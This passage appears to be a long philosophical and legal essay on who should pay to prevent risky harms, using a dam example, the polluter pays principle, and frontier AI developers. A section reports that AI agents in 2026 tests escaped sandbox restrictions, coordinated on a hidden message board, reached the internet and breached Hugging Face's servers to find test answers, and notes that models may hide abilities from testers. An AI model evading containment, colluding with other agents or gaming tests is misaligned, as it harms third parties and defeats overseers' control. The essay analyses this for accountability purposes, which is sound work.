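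A different objection is that many people can share a financial cost. When a boulder is rolling towards a victim who can push it back at the man who started it, somebody will be hurt. But when a wrongdoer has caused a woman to lose her leg, nobody has to bear a serious loss to replace it, because a million people could each pay a penny for a £10,000 artificial one. The dam owner might similarly suggest that the 500 villagers pay $2,000 each.

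Steel answers with a case in which a swimmer will drown because of another person's wrongdoing. A lifeguard could organise bystanders into a human chain but refuses, and the swimmer can reach safety only by harming the wrongdoer. The swimmer is permitted to do this, even though others could have made it unnecessary. The lifeguard, however, may have wronged the wrongdoer by refusing. This is a problem for charities, which could often organise a collection. Their best answer is that the lifeguard could have spared someone an injury while burdening others very little, whereas a collection in the village would take money from the people in danger to protect the profits of the man who endangers them.

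The hardest case for Steel involves someone who threatens another person without doing anything. The wind blows her down a well, and she will crush the man at the bottom unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. Steel thinks the man may shoot, yet finds it hard to believe that she would owe him compensation if she landed on him and survived. He suggests two answers. Either she isn't liable even when the man may shoot her, and something else justifies the shot, or she would have to pay compensation after all. He admits that intuitions about such cases vary. The dam owner is not much like her, because he chose to fill his reservoir.

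The thesis also challenges the view that only blameworthy people are liable. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, points out that people can owe compensation in English private law without being morally culpable, although culpability often makes a difference. For example, a man who causes damage during a schizophrenic episode can owe compensation. Someone who shares Ferzan's view of self-defence could answer, as with the dog that attacks a neighbour, that liability to pay requires less fault than liability to be killed. That would weaken Steel's thesis, but it would make it easier to justify charging a careful but dangerous company.

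### The polluter pays principle

Governments have long made people pay to prevent harm, without relying on any theory of self-defence. In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the *polluter pays principle* in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects*. Under this principle, polluters should pay for the measures that public authorities choose to keep the environment in an acceptable state, generally without subsidies.

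Its rationale is economic. If a factory can pollute for free, its goods will be too cheap and people will buy too many of them. Once the factory pays for filters, the price includes the cost of preventing the pollution. Careful and reckless owners get the same bill because the aim is to correct prices.

Ordinary pollution is more or less certain, while the dam is only a risk. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) deals with accident risks at sites like chemical plants. Under it, operators should pay for reasonable preventive measures that the authorities introduce before an accident. Governments may also charge dangerous sites higher fees to cover detailed inspections or an emergency plan for a particular plant. This is close to what the argument about priorities requires, since the operator pays for precautions against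 an accident that will probably never happen.

If an accident happens, the operator usually pays first to contain the pollution and can then reclaim the money from anyone else who caused it. The 1989 rules treat compensation for victims' economic losses separately. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the polluter-pays principle originally covered only control measures and was later extended to cleanup and compensation. So it covered prevention before repair, while Steel starts with attackers and works towards people who already owe damages.

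The 1989 recommendation allows exceptions. The state may pay if an unforeseeable natural disaster was the only cause, and governments may relax the rule if enforcing it at once would have severe social and economic consequences. The recommendation also excludes nuclear and military sites. The principle is less strict than its name suggests because of these limits and because OECD recommendations are not legally binding. Some treaties go further. OSPAR's *Polluter Pays Principle* page describes a 1992 convention on the marine environment that requires polluters to bear the costs of preventing, controlling and reducing pollution.

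On the budget route, the polluter pays principle may be the only ethical principle a bystander needs, but it does not support the liability discount. Governments that adopt the principle expect some of the expense to appear in the price of the owner's electricity, so his customers may pay part of it.

Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* applies the idea to AI companies, arguing that those that knowingly create costly problems for the public should help pay for the recovery. That proposal concerns cleanup, so the case for charging companies before harm occurs depends on the part of the principle that covers hazardous sites.

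### Who acts and who pays

Someone who has a duty to pay for a precaution may be the wrong person to carry it out. The dam owner might hire the cheapest builder, or choose an engineer who tells him what he wants to hear. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in the ethics of humanitarian intervention, where they ask which state must send its army into another country to stop atrocities such as genocide.

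James Pattison argues that the duty to intervene falls on the most legitimate state. Legitimacy here depends mainly on how effectively the state would protect people, but also on whether it represents the opinions of those involved and would fight by the rules. Hjorthen (2017), in *Who Should Intervene?*, objects that this can be unfair. If one state scores 80 out of 100 for legitimacy and four others score between 76 and 79, the first has the whole duty to intervene. Pattison's test also ignores history, although a state that sold weapons to the killers seems to have a stronger duty to stop them than an equally capable state that did not.

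Hjorthen still puts the victims first. He would use a state's past wrongs to choose between states only when the choice makes no difference to the people who need protection. So on his view, a state that helped to cause a massacre but has a weak army should not intervene if another state's stronger army would save more lives.

That seems to let the guilty state off lightly. Hjorthen (2019), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Burden-Sharing Justice*, suggests separating the duty to intervene from the duty to pay for it. A large coalition of armies is hard to run, as a peacekeeping mission in Congo with staff from 48 countries showed, but many states can pay into a fund without getting in each other's way. He also expects that sharing the cost would lead to more rescues, because governments refuse to intervene when the cost is too high, though he notes that nobody has tested this. If he is right,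 donors might also be more willing to help at the dam if someone else paid for the materials.

The philosopher Cécile Fabre proposed an earlier version of this idea, in which states responsible for the violence should pay for an intervention but stay out of the fighting. Hjorthen and Duus-Otterström (2016) raise two doubts about it in *Humanitarian intervention and historical responsibility*. A state that only pays escapes the worst burden, the deaths of its soldiers. Local people may also distrust an intervention that a guilty state pays for as much as one it carries out.

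Their first doubt matters less for the dam, because the worst cost of building an embankment is money, which is not true of going to war. The second is more serious, because villagers have good reason to distrust an engineer who depends on the owner for his next contract. The owner could instead pay into a fund, much as Hjorthen imagines states paying into a common fund, and the village or public authority that controls it could choose the engineer.

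The comparison is limited because Hjorthen discusses what outside states owe after a government has failed to protect people in its territory or is killing them itself. The dam owner is more like that government than like an outsider who once sold it weapons. That he should pay is therefore easier to see than in Hjorthen's cases, and the debate doesn't help to establish it. The debate does show that the people best placed to prevent a harm need not bear the cost.

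### Paying first and claiming the money back

The party that prevents the harm and the party that pays for it can also act at different times. Suppose heavy rain is coming and a court would take months to make the owner do anything, so a charity builds the $1 million embankment now and bills him later.

The moral argument for repaying the charity resembles Tadros's case of Alice and Betty. The owner should have paid, and the charity did so only because he failed to act. If he did not have to repay it, he would profit from other people's decency, and other owners would learn to wait for a charity to act.

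He might reply that since someone else was willing to pay, it was never necessary to charge him. Steel considers a similar objection, that injured people can recover damages even if their own insurance would cover the loss. He first answers that they are also entitled to have the wrongdoer correct the injustice, but he isn't sure that this is enough. If someone is about to break a woman's leg unjustly but not culpably, and she has a potion that will heal it almost immediately, she may do very little to him to prevent the break. The embankment is different because a charity that pays for it has $1 million less for malaria nets.

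Tort law's *rescue doctrine* treats some rescuers as victims of whoever created the danger. In *Wagner v. International Railway*, a New York case from 1921, a passenger fell from a train on a bridge after the crew left the doors open. His cousin went back along the bridge to look for him, fell and was hurt. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue", and that a railway that wrongs a passenger may also wrong the man who tries to save him.

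The doctrine deals mainly with injuries to rescuers. A charity that spends money is in a weaker position, because common-law courts have traditionally been reluctant to reimburse volunteers for benefits nobody asked for. Public authorities are in a stronger position under the 1989 rules, which allow them to deal with an accident at once and recover the reasonable cost from whoever caused it.

The courts have reason to be reluctant, because the owner might have removed the danger for less. If he could have made the dam safe for $300,000, a charity that builds a $1 million embankment without asking him has spent $700,000 more than necessary. It could fairly claim $300,000. An English judgment from 1823, which Steel quotes, allows someone to deal with certain dangers on another person's land without notice when the threat to lives or property is too urgent to wait. In other cases, the person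 who wants to intervene is supposed to go to court. Reimbursement could sensibly follow the same distinction, so the charity should warn the owner first if there is time, and can expect to recover more if there isn't.

Even an uncertain claim can be worth having. If the charity has a 60 percent chance of getting its $1 million back and spends $100,000 on lawyers, the embankment costs it $500,000 on average. That is half the cost of protecting the village by the river, where it has no one to sue. But the charity needs the full $1 million upfront, and it may have to wait years to find out whether it will be repaid.

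### How large a charge can be

Self-defence is subject to necessity and proportionality, and Steel argues that these conditions explain why it is easier to justify taking someone's money than injuring him. If a man is about to break your finger and you can stop him only by killing him, you may not kill him, because death is out of proportion to a broken finger. You may still make him pay for the doctor afterwards, because a medical bill is proportionate.

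Charging people money has other advantages over defensive harm. A charge can be as small as the risk requires, which is not possible with killing. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, even a careful driver's one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian can justify a precaution that costs him a dollar. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a charge can also be refunded with interest, but an injury can't be undone.

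Necessity means that the owner has to pay only for the cheapest precaution that works as well as the alternatives. If a new valve makes the dam as safe as lowering the water, he is liable only for the valve. Necessity also means that, if stopping would end the danger, he shouldn't have to pay more for protection than he would lose by stopping, since he can always drain the reservoir instead.

Proportionality is harder to apply when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose the precautions would remove the whole risk and a fair charge is at most $100,000 per expected death, the cost of protecting the village below the dam.

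| Chance of disaster | Lives at stake | Expected deaths | Largest fair charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 500 | 10 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 | 0.0005 | $50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 | $800 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 | $800,000 |

The first two rows seem reasonable. Nobody should have to spend $1 million to remove a one in a million chance of flooding a village. The last two rows are more troubling. Anyone who can persuade a court that a laboratory has a one in a billion chance of ending the world could bill it $800,000, and an imaginative critic could make that case against almost any laboratory.

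One way to avoid this is to refuse to add up tiny risks across very many people, as the contractualists did when they compared bed nets with work on extinction. Each person on earth then has a claim to about ten cents' worth of protection, which looks weak next to the loss of a whole business. But if the business has a million shareholders, an $800 million bill averages $800 each, and it's less clear whose claim is stronger.

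A better answer is that engineers have seen dams fail, so they can give reasons for a figure of 2 percent, while nobody has seen the world end. A person who says one in a billion could as easily have said one in a trillion, which would cut the largest fair charge from $800,000 to $800. Under the OECD's test, whether a measure is reasonable depends on the threats that exist when the authorities decide and on the interests at stake. The OECD also recommends consulting the operator first. A sensible first step would be a small charge for finding out how large the risk is. If an inspection costs $20,000 and the owner refuses to allow it, his refusal is a reason to charge him more.

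The charge should also depend on how much the precaution reduces the risk. A precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much as one that removes all of it, however terrible the disaster would be.

Fault can raise the limit. English courts may order someone to stop violating a neighbour's rights, or they may let him continue and pay damages instead. Steel points out that under the traditional test, the defendant's loss must be much greater than the neighbour's for him to avoid the order, because the order must be oppressive to him and the harm to her must be small. Steel thinks the law may discount the defendant's losses further if he is culpable. The reckless dam owner could then owe more than $100,000 per expected death, while a careful one might owe no more than that.

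Someone who imposes a risk can owe less if the people at risk are partly at fault. A driver who was hurt more badly because he chose not to wear a seat belt may receive less in damages. If the villagers had built their houses in the dam's spillway after the owner warned them not to, they should probably pay part of the cost.

Other people's losses also count, for example if lowering the water would cut the power to a hospital. Steel mentions doctors who practise defensively because they fear lawsuits, so some patients get worse care. Making the owner pay can be fair to him and still be a mistake if it leads every dam operator to shut down and burn coal.

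### Why liability to pay does not license private force

Suppose the court is slow and the owner refuses to negotiate. His liability to lose $1 million would not by itself entitle the villagers to threaten him or beat him up until he lowers the water, because he could still have a legitimate complaint about being injured even if he had none about paying.

The first problem with violence is that the villagers have lawful alternatives. They can sue, complain to a regulator, publish the engineers' warnings or campaign for a new law. Defensive force has to be necessary, so they can't justify hurting him while any of these might work. Because the danger is a 2 percent chance over a year, hoping that violence would be quicker doesn't make it necessary.

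English law is strict about this even for property. In a 1993 case, a landowner wanted the right to remove a neighbour's garage wall. The court refused because there was no emergency, the case raised difficult questions of law and fact, and knocking down the wall would have been out of all proportion to the damage.

Steel argues that necessity and proportionality explain most of why a court may seize someone's savings when his victim may not. The difference therefore need not mean that the court's permission comes from something other than the victim's rights. Private people are more likely than courts to punish the wrong person or demand too much, so as long as a court is available, private enforcement isn't the least harmful way to get the money. It can also lead to fights that injure others. The owner may be liable to pay $1 million whoever collects it, but the villagers still have to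 leave the collecting to the court.

Violence is also unlikely to make the dam safer. Injuring the owner doesn't lower the water, and his deputy would probably take over with more guards and less patience for critics. The village would also lose public sympathy that might have helped its case. In a field with several rival companies, such as frontier AI, an attack on one person wouldn't change the technology or the competition.

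Responsibility for a modern enterprise is usually spread over many people. The dam may have directors, engineers, lenders and thousands of shareholders, as well as a regulator who approved the plans and customers who like cheap electricity. Each is responsible for a small part of the risk, and some may have argued for a lower water level. Few of them, if any, would be liable to bodily harm for such a small share. An attack does severe harm to one person, probably whoever was easiest to reach, whereas a charge on the company can spread the cost among its owners.

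The threat is uncertain as well. In 49 years out of 50 the dam would have held, so the attacker would have injured someone to prevent a flood that was not going to happen. His sincere conviction does not justify the attack either, because people who are wrong about a danger are often as sure as people who are right, and a rule that let everyone act on such convictions would permit both to do harm. The larger the disaster someone imagines, the more harm he will think he may do to prevent it, so the more important it is that others check his reasoning.

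Finally, private people lack the authority to decide for everyone else. Steel imagines a woman pushing a car out of her parking space when a passer-by insists on helping. If she tells him to mind his own business, he can no longer say that he is defending her rights. At the dam there are 500 people to ask, and some may work there or prefer a small risk of flooding to a fight with the owner. Where a danger threatens the whole world, nobody can claim to have everyone's permission. A court or legislature can at least hear the different sides and make a decision that binds them all.

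Courts can also do more than the villagers could. Someone who defies a court order wrongs the court as well as the person it was protecting, and Steel thinks this can justify more force than the original wrong would. If the owner ignores an order to lower the water, the state may fine or jail him, which the villagers may not do because they have no authority over him.

If the courts got it wrong or the regulator were corrupt, that would remove only the first reason against violence. The attack would still be unlikely to work and would still fall on someone with a small share of the responsibility, and the danger and the attacker's authority would be as doubtful as before. The villagers could appeal, go to the newspapers, vote out the people who protect the owner or, in the worst case, move away. If the dam actually began to crack while the gates were unattended, a villager who opened them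 to let the water out safely would be doing something much closer to cutting back a branch.

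## Whether frontier AI developers are liable

The dam owner is reckless by stipulation, but for real companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, premise 2 depends on evidence. We need to know whether frontier AI systems pose a serious risk, whether the companies that build them know it, and, if so, whether they have a justification or at least an excuse for imposing it.

A justification makes an act right, as when an owner fills his reservoir to save the village from drought. An excuse leaves the act wrong but reduces the blame, as when someone else drugged the person who did it. On McMahan's responsibility account, a good enough justification removes liability but an excuse does not. On Ferzan's culpability account, either one removes it.

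### Two dangers of different sizes

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could break into software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and gave them fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to measure what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, meaning models that take actions on their own, exploited flaws in a shared service for installing software and used the service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. From July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test.

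Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems.

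Other developers have had similar incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems in testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies.

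These cases leave little doubt that a developer's own tests can harm strangers, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the economic damage was small. The claim of a larger danger is an informed forecast extrapolated from such cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm more capable than OpenAI's but no better behaved could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

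Estimates of the chance of extinction are much less certain. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) argues that people can, perhaps soon, build machines far better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires, and that such a machine may pursue goals of its own unless its makers learn to align it with human values. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023. A commenter on Soares's essay used a forecast of 0.38 percent before 2100.

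Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) poses a more basic danger than a rogue AI, because it would give power to whoever has it and make dangerous technologies easier to get. He thinks some people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, keeping AI under its makers' control would remove only part of the risk.

Developers also grade their own models, often in *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's first grading scheme, as Häggström describes it, rated risks from Low to Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical grade for cyber capabilities. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 states that without safeguards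 the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These grades describe what a model could do more than how likely it is to cause harm. Häggström also doubts the tests behind them, because no finite set of tests covers every situation, a clever enough model might hide its abilities, and testers have to run a model before they know whether it is safe to run. He made that last point in August 2025, and eleven months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

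### What the developers knew

The heads of the leading companies can't plausibly claim to be unaware of the larger danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, and that year he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Amodei called building AI too fast "reckless" in a September 2026 essay, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

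Not everyone takes such statements at face value. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, a finance professor told CBS News that companies going public usually list many risks. A warning that a product might end the world is also an advertisement for its power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for caution is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the filing plays the danger down, as he explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

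Even if the warnings were marketing, that would not help the developers much. In Ferzan's example, a prankster who points an empty gun at a stranger has no complaint if the stranger shoots him. Similarly, a company that exaggerated a danger to impress investors could hardly object if the people it frightened made it pay for an inspection.

Knowing that AI is dangerous in general is different from knowing that a particular test is about to go wrong. OpenAI had several warnings before July 11:

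| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note on the improvised message board |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the agents and decide not to stop the test |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashes the software service |
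| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and the agents set up a new board |
| July 11 | The agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers |

Hugging Face's chief executive told The Record that he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). If he is right, OpenAI did not cause the breach on purpose, but it may still have been reckless or negligent. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not understand the significance of the message board that another team had noticed in May. The staff who let the test continue in June knew that agents had got round their restrictions, though perhaps not that outsiders were in danger.

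So the company may have had enough information to be reckless although no single employee did. This is a problem for Ferzan's account, which depends on an individual's state of mind and does not cover negligence. Her defenders could answer that the managers consciously took a risk when they ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards and no clear rule about who should be told about warnings. OpenAI says it has since made that rule clearer.

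On August 26, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Amodei writes that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. After these warnings, a developer that runs similar tests without monitoring them can't say that nobody could have foreseen the result.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks developers have even more reason to hold back than the driver, because far more lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

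The obvious reply is that AI offers much more than five minutes. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI because AI might remove other threats to humanity. Häggström answers that the danger would add up if each new model carried that risk. After 35 releases, extinction would be more likely than not.

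If the benefits outweigh the danger, developers are like McMahan's justified bomber pilot and, on McMahan's account, are not liable. But even if building AI is justified, skipping a given precaution may not be. For example, selling electricity may justify having a dam but not refusing to inspect it.

The July incident shows the difference. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had some reason to leave off controls that would have masked what the models could do. It is harder to see what it gained by leaving off monitors, which only observe the models, and no cure depended on doing so.

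A slowdown is a more demanding precaution. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. But if AI will save lives, delaying it will also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, about the same as the expected loss from a 0.4 percent chance that all eight billion people die.

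If only people alive today count, someone who expects a year's delay to cut the chance of extinction by two percentage points should favour the delay. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1 percent should not, but could still insist that OpenAI switch on its monitors.

Developers might also compare themselves to Tadros's rescuer, who is not liable if his attempt to save an unconscious woman goes wrong. But the rescuer makes a considerable sacrifice, whereas Anthropic, according to Karpf, has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Surgeons are also paid to take risks with other people's lives, but they get their patients' consent first.

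### Consent

Häggström also thinks it seems unjust for developers to go ahead without the public's democratic consent, though he doubts that the medical idea of informed consent fits the case. A patient can refuse an operation, but if everyone on earth could refuse a technology, any one person could block it, and most large projects would stop. If people can't refuse, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

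Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw nothing like this. Politicians now debate the question openly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while President Trump has rejected even a slowdown. But American voters can't consent for the billions of people elsewhere who face the same risk.

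Lack of consent isn't decisive on its own. Careful drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, though the risks they impose are tiny and most pedestrians also benefit from traffic. Consent matters more as the risk grows. If the 500 villagers had understood the 2 percent chance and voted for high water and cheap electricity, the owner would have a strong defence against being made to lower the water level. His defence against paying for an inspection would be much weaker, unless they had voted against that too.

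### Excuses

Experts disagree deeply about the size of the risk, so a developer could sincerely believe it is negligible. On Ferzan's account, such a developer is not liable, because it is not aware of imposing a risk. Awkwardly, a company whose leaders warn the public could then be liable, while a rival that takes the same risks but sees no danger would not be, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about the risks.

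The responsibility account avoids this problem because it makes liability depend only on whether the danger was foreseeable. A developer may think that the experts who warn of catastrophe are wrong, but it can't say that the possibility never came up. Quong's test depends on what a person's evidence permits, so a company can't escape liability by refusing to look.

Developers can also object that most of what they do is lawful, and that it is unfair to charge them for breaking rules that didn't exist. This is a good objection to punishment but a weaker one to paying for future precautions, for which the OECD would charge even a careful operator with a valid licence. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should answer for harms they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei's standard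 covers negligence, but it concerns harms that have already happened.

Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies to limit the pace of progress are legally difficult without government support. A developer has an excuse for not joining an agreement the law forbids, but that excuse does not cover failing to monitor its own tests.

The companies spend money and time on safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to add more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says its response to the July attack has caused significant costs and delays.

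A developer that already pays for some precautions is less culpable, because the spending is evidence of concern for the people at risk, and the developer owes only the cost of the rest. How much more developers owe is in dispute. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that the company can build AI safely. Anthropic could afford more, since by Mowshowitz's count it has $131 billion on hand.

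In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which was one of its main safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause without them only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Changing a voluntary policy openly is not a wrong in itself, although people may have joined the company because of the old one. But Anthropic has now described a situation in which it would continue without adequate safeguards. If that situation arose, continuing would be hard to describe as anything but a conscious risk.

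Amodei (2026) gives a different impression in his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that good choices can make the risks very small. He means this as a defence of building AI, but it also strengthens the case for liability. The more the danger depends on developers' choices, the less developers resemble McMahan's falling man, who has no control over his fall.

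Developers also reply that a rival would build the same systems anyway, but critics such as Häggström dispute that this excuses them.

The money at stake is not much of an excuse either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei describing AI as a "glittering prize" that makes restraint very difficult for human civilisation, which may well explain how companies behave. But Tadros's Xavier pressed the button that could kill five people because he would get £500, and the money didn't make it any less fair to stop him at his own expense.

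### Who would pay first

A frontier model depends on the work and money of many people, so the cost of preventing its risks has to be assigned to particular people. As in Tadros's case of Alice and Betty, the most responsible of those who are liable should bear it first.

The firm developing the AI is liable for the cost of most precautions. It decides which models to train, how to test them and which safeguards to use, and it expects to profit. It can also pay without imposing a crushing loss on any one person.

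**Executives** know the most about the danger and have the most power over it. At Anthropic, as Mowshowitz notes, the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company, so they can't easily blame their shareholders. But the firm should pay for monitoring and security, because they are running costs of the business. Executives should be personally liable for their own wrongdoing, such as suppressing a warning.

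**Researchers** vary more. Some joined a developer because they believe their work makes AI safer, and others have little influence over what the company releases. Most have a small share of the responsibility and should be far down the list. An engineer who hid evidence of an escape would move to the top, like the dam owner who forged a report.

**Investors** lose share value when the firm pays. Anyone who buys Anthropic's shares after reading its filing has had fair warning of the risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Investors with no say in the company's decisions have little reason to owe more than their lost share value.

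**Cloud providers**, which rent out the computers that run AI models, earn large sums from developers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. Providers could make safety a condition of their contracts, but they don't design or test the models they host. They should rank behind the developer in liability, and pay more if they keep serving a developer they know is reckless.

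A user who turns a model into a weapon is more culpable than the company that sold it to him, and he should pay first if he can be stopped at his own expense. But nobody knows who he is before the attack, so the company has to pay for safeguards against misuse, just as the less guilty dam owner pays when the forger has left the country. Ordinary users contribute so little to the danger that there is no point in billing them separately.

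Governments are like the regulator who approved the dam. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and describes similar hostility in China's state media to a slowdown. A government that urges companies to go faster for strategic reasons takes on some responsibility and should share the cost. But its money comes from taxpayers, who are among the people at risk, so it should normally pay only after the firm has.

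Costs also have to be divided among the developers. Under Amodei's principle that responsibility should follow fault, OpenAI would pay the most for the July attack. For future precautions, it makes more sense to start by charging the developers that train the most dangerous models and protect them least. A careful company would then pay less than a careless one with equally powerful models.

### Which assumptions lead to liability

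Whether developers are liable depends on the account of liability and the facts. The table compares three possibilities. In the first, the risk of catastrophe is serious and developers omit reasonable precautions without a good excuse. In the second, the risk is equally serious, but developers reasonably but mistakenly believe that the benefits justify it. In the third, only smaller incidents like the July attack are a real danger.

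| Account | Serious risk, no good excuse | Serious risk, reasonable mistake | Only smaller incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Yes, if people have a right against the risk itself | The same, since fault doesn't matter | Yes, if break-ins will otherwise happen |
| Responsibility | Yes, if a risk is enough before a threat is under way | The same, since a mistaken justification doesn't count | Yes, on the same condition |
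| Culpability | Yes, for those who know of the risk and carry on | No | Only for those who knowingly ignore warnings |
| Moral status | Yes, since their evidence does not permit the risk | No, if their evidence permits it | Yes, if they keep testing without adequate controls |
| Enforceable duty | Yes | Yes, though the duty is weaker | Yes, for precautions in proportion to the harm |

If the benefits justify the risk, developers are not liable under the responsibility or culpability accounts. They might still be liable under Tadros's duty account, because they make money from the danger and are the people best able to reduce it. They might therefore owe something towards safety even if they do nothing wrong, like the owner of the dam that an earthquake weakened.

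If instead the danger of catastrophe is imaginary but the companies' leaders believe in it, they resemble a man who pulls the trigger of an empty gun he believes is loaded. They might be culpable, but there would be no catastrophe to prevent, so at most they might owe the cost of finding out that the danger was imaginary.

A reader who doubts the larger danger can therefore still accept much of premise 2. The Hugging Face attack happened, and developers owe the people whose systems they endanger better isolation, better monitoring and a rule for stopping a test that has gone wrong. But this does little to support the comparison with aid, because these precautions would mostly prevent stolen data and broken servers, and a donor who wants to save lives would do better to buy malaria nets.

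Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but not impossible falls in between. Suppose outside inspection would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would avert 800,000 expected deaths, so at $100,000 per death the largest fair charge would be $80 billion. A sceptic who thinks the estimated cut in risk is a thousand times too high would still allow a charge of $80 million.

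## Making developers pay through courts and insurance

If developers owe money for precautions, someone still has to make them spend it. Lawsuits can do this even though courts mostly award damages after an injury, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money preventing it.

Suppose a flood from the dam would kill all 500 villagers, and a court would award $10 million for each death. The owner would owe $5 billion. With a 2 percent chance of a flood this year, his expected bill is $100 million, and he can avoid it by giving up $1 million in sales. If he cares about money, he will lower the water without anyone having to sue him.

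Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a *negative externality*. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that this is the core problem with frontier AI, since developers don't bear much of the risk they create. The threat of damages puts the cost back on them, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions work best. The dam owner, for example, might find a cheap valve that no regulator has heard of. Weil would make tort law the main instrument of AI policy, whereas GovAI thinks tort law should fill the gap until regulation is in place and support it afterwards.

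The owner's calculation changes if the families would probably lose in court, or if he could never pay what he owed. Either could be true of an AI developer.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Someone who sues for *negligence* has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this is the only tort claim that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence suits premise 1 quite well, because only a careless developer has to pay. It also covers developers who never noticed the danger, whom Ferzan's account of self-defence does not hold liable.

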